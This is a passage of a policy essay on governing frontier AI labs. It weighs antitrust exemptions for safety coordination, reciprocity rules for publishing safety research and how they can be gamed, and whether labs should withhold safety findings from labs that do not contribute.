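The two halves of the bargain also conflict. The Just Security article calls for labs to cooperate, partly to delay the spread of powerful cyber capabilities to open-weight models, but releasing American weights could shorten that delay.

Some critics suspect that labs would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many people at the labs sincerely hold their views on safety. He also points out that the labs are vulnerable to cheaper rivals (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation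 has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

Scheduled releases would answer only part of this objection. They would increase competition among older models, but the labs could still coordinate on the newest ones, where they earn the most. Free models from OpenAI and Google might also take users from smaller American open-weight developers, such as Thinking Machines.

Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. If OpenAI is right that labs can already cooperate on safety, the labs may decline the Manhattan Institute's offer because they would be giving away models in exchange for legal permission they mostly have already.

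A better version would separate permission to share warnings and fixes from permission to coordinate delays. Any developer could share warnings and fixes without owing anything, since the public benefits when it does. Labs that wanted to coordinate delays would owe something in return, because customers would get new products later and might pay more for old ones. These labs could release model weights on a schedule where the tests allow it, and otherwise pay into the research fund.

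### How reciprocity rules fail

Companies can meet almost any quota with work of little value. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, considers a journal in which the operators of AI agents earn credits by reviewing papers and use them to publish their own. He warns that such a system could encourage superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to new participants. Labs would face similar temptations. A lab required to publish five safety papers a year could split one study into five, and two labs could praise each other's weak papers.

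Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, and independent researchers could likewise judge a sample of each lab's contributions by whether anyone else had been able to use them. This would take more work than counting papers and lead to arguments, but a count alone would reward the wrong things.

Reciprocity can also create clubs that shut out small developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when its competitors can release their models. President Trump's adviser David Sacks objects that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules, while developers of many small custom models cannot. If an audit cost $2 million, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 20%.

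Small companies can release dangerous models, so they should not all be exempt. Payments should depend on a developer's revenue, and safety tests should depend on what its model can do. Public money should cover the tests for developers who cannot afford them. Small developers also need a way to read shared findings without first joining the club.

Voluntary promises are often too vague. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or specify how close it must be, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

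The White House accord of September 2026 is more precise, with dates that outsiders can check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor can only measure a company against the standards that company has adopted. Amodei has written that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," though an American law could do little to make DeepSeek publish its safety research.

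Rules that reward openness can push labs to release things that should stay private. A lab that is short of publications near a deadline may publish more detail about an attack than it otherwise would. Regulators could reduce this pressure by giving labs full credit for reporting the problem confidentially to a government institute or to the developers who need to fix it.

### Should labs have to contribute before they receive safety findings?

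A rule that only contributors may read the results would give labs a strong reason to contribute. In the earlier example of five labs, the threat to stop sharing kept the arrangement going. But withholding safety findings harms people who had no part in the dispute. If Anthropic withheld a fix from xAI because xAI publishes no safety research, Grok would be less safe for its users and for anyone those users could harm.

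Suppose a method would cut the chance of a serious accident at a non-contributing lab from 5% to 3%. Withholding it leaves an extra two percentage points of risk until that lab starts to contribute. Suppose also that accidents at different labs are equally bad, and that the lab's own research could cut the risk elsewhere by two points. Threatening to withhold the method is then worthwhile only if the lab is more likely than not to give in. If its research could cut the risk elsewhere by only half a point, the lab would have to be more than 80% likely to give in.

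The second case seems more realistic, because labs that publish no safety research often have less of it to offer. They may also have the most to learn, as the failing safety grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral suggest.

The threat is also hard to believe, because a lab that publishes a safety method partly to prevent an industry-wide scandal hurts itself by withholding it. A non-contributor that understands this can wait. Labs should not rely on a threat that is unlikely to work and does damage when it fails.

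Conditional sharing also requires secrecy, because a lab cannot publish a paper for everyone except one competitor. Universities, start-ups and open-model developers would lose access along with the lab that refused to contribute. Independent researchers would have less chance to find mistakes in the work. A group of large labs that shared only with each other would also look more like a cartel.

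Labs can make other benefits conditional with much less harm. They could require a contribution from anyone who wants to use a shared computing cluster, or publicly recognize only companies that contribute. They could also charge for techniques that mainly make a product more attractive. Dual-use methods are harder to classify, but a lab that claims one is purely commercial should have to explain why withholding it would not leave other models less safe.

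Some details, such as a working attack on a model's safeguards, should still go only to people who can repair the model and keep the attack secret. A developer whose model is vulnerable needs to be warned even if it has never published safety research, while a regular contributor with poor security may have to receive only a summary.
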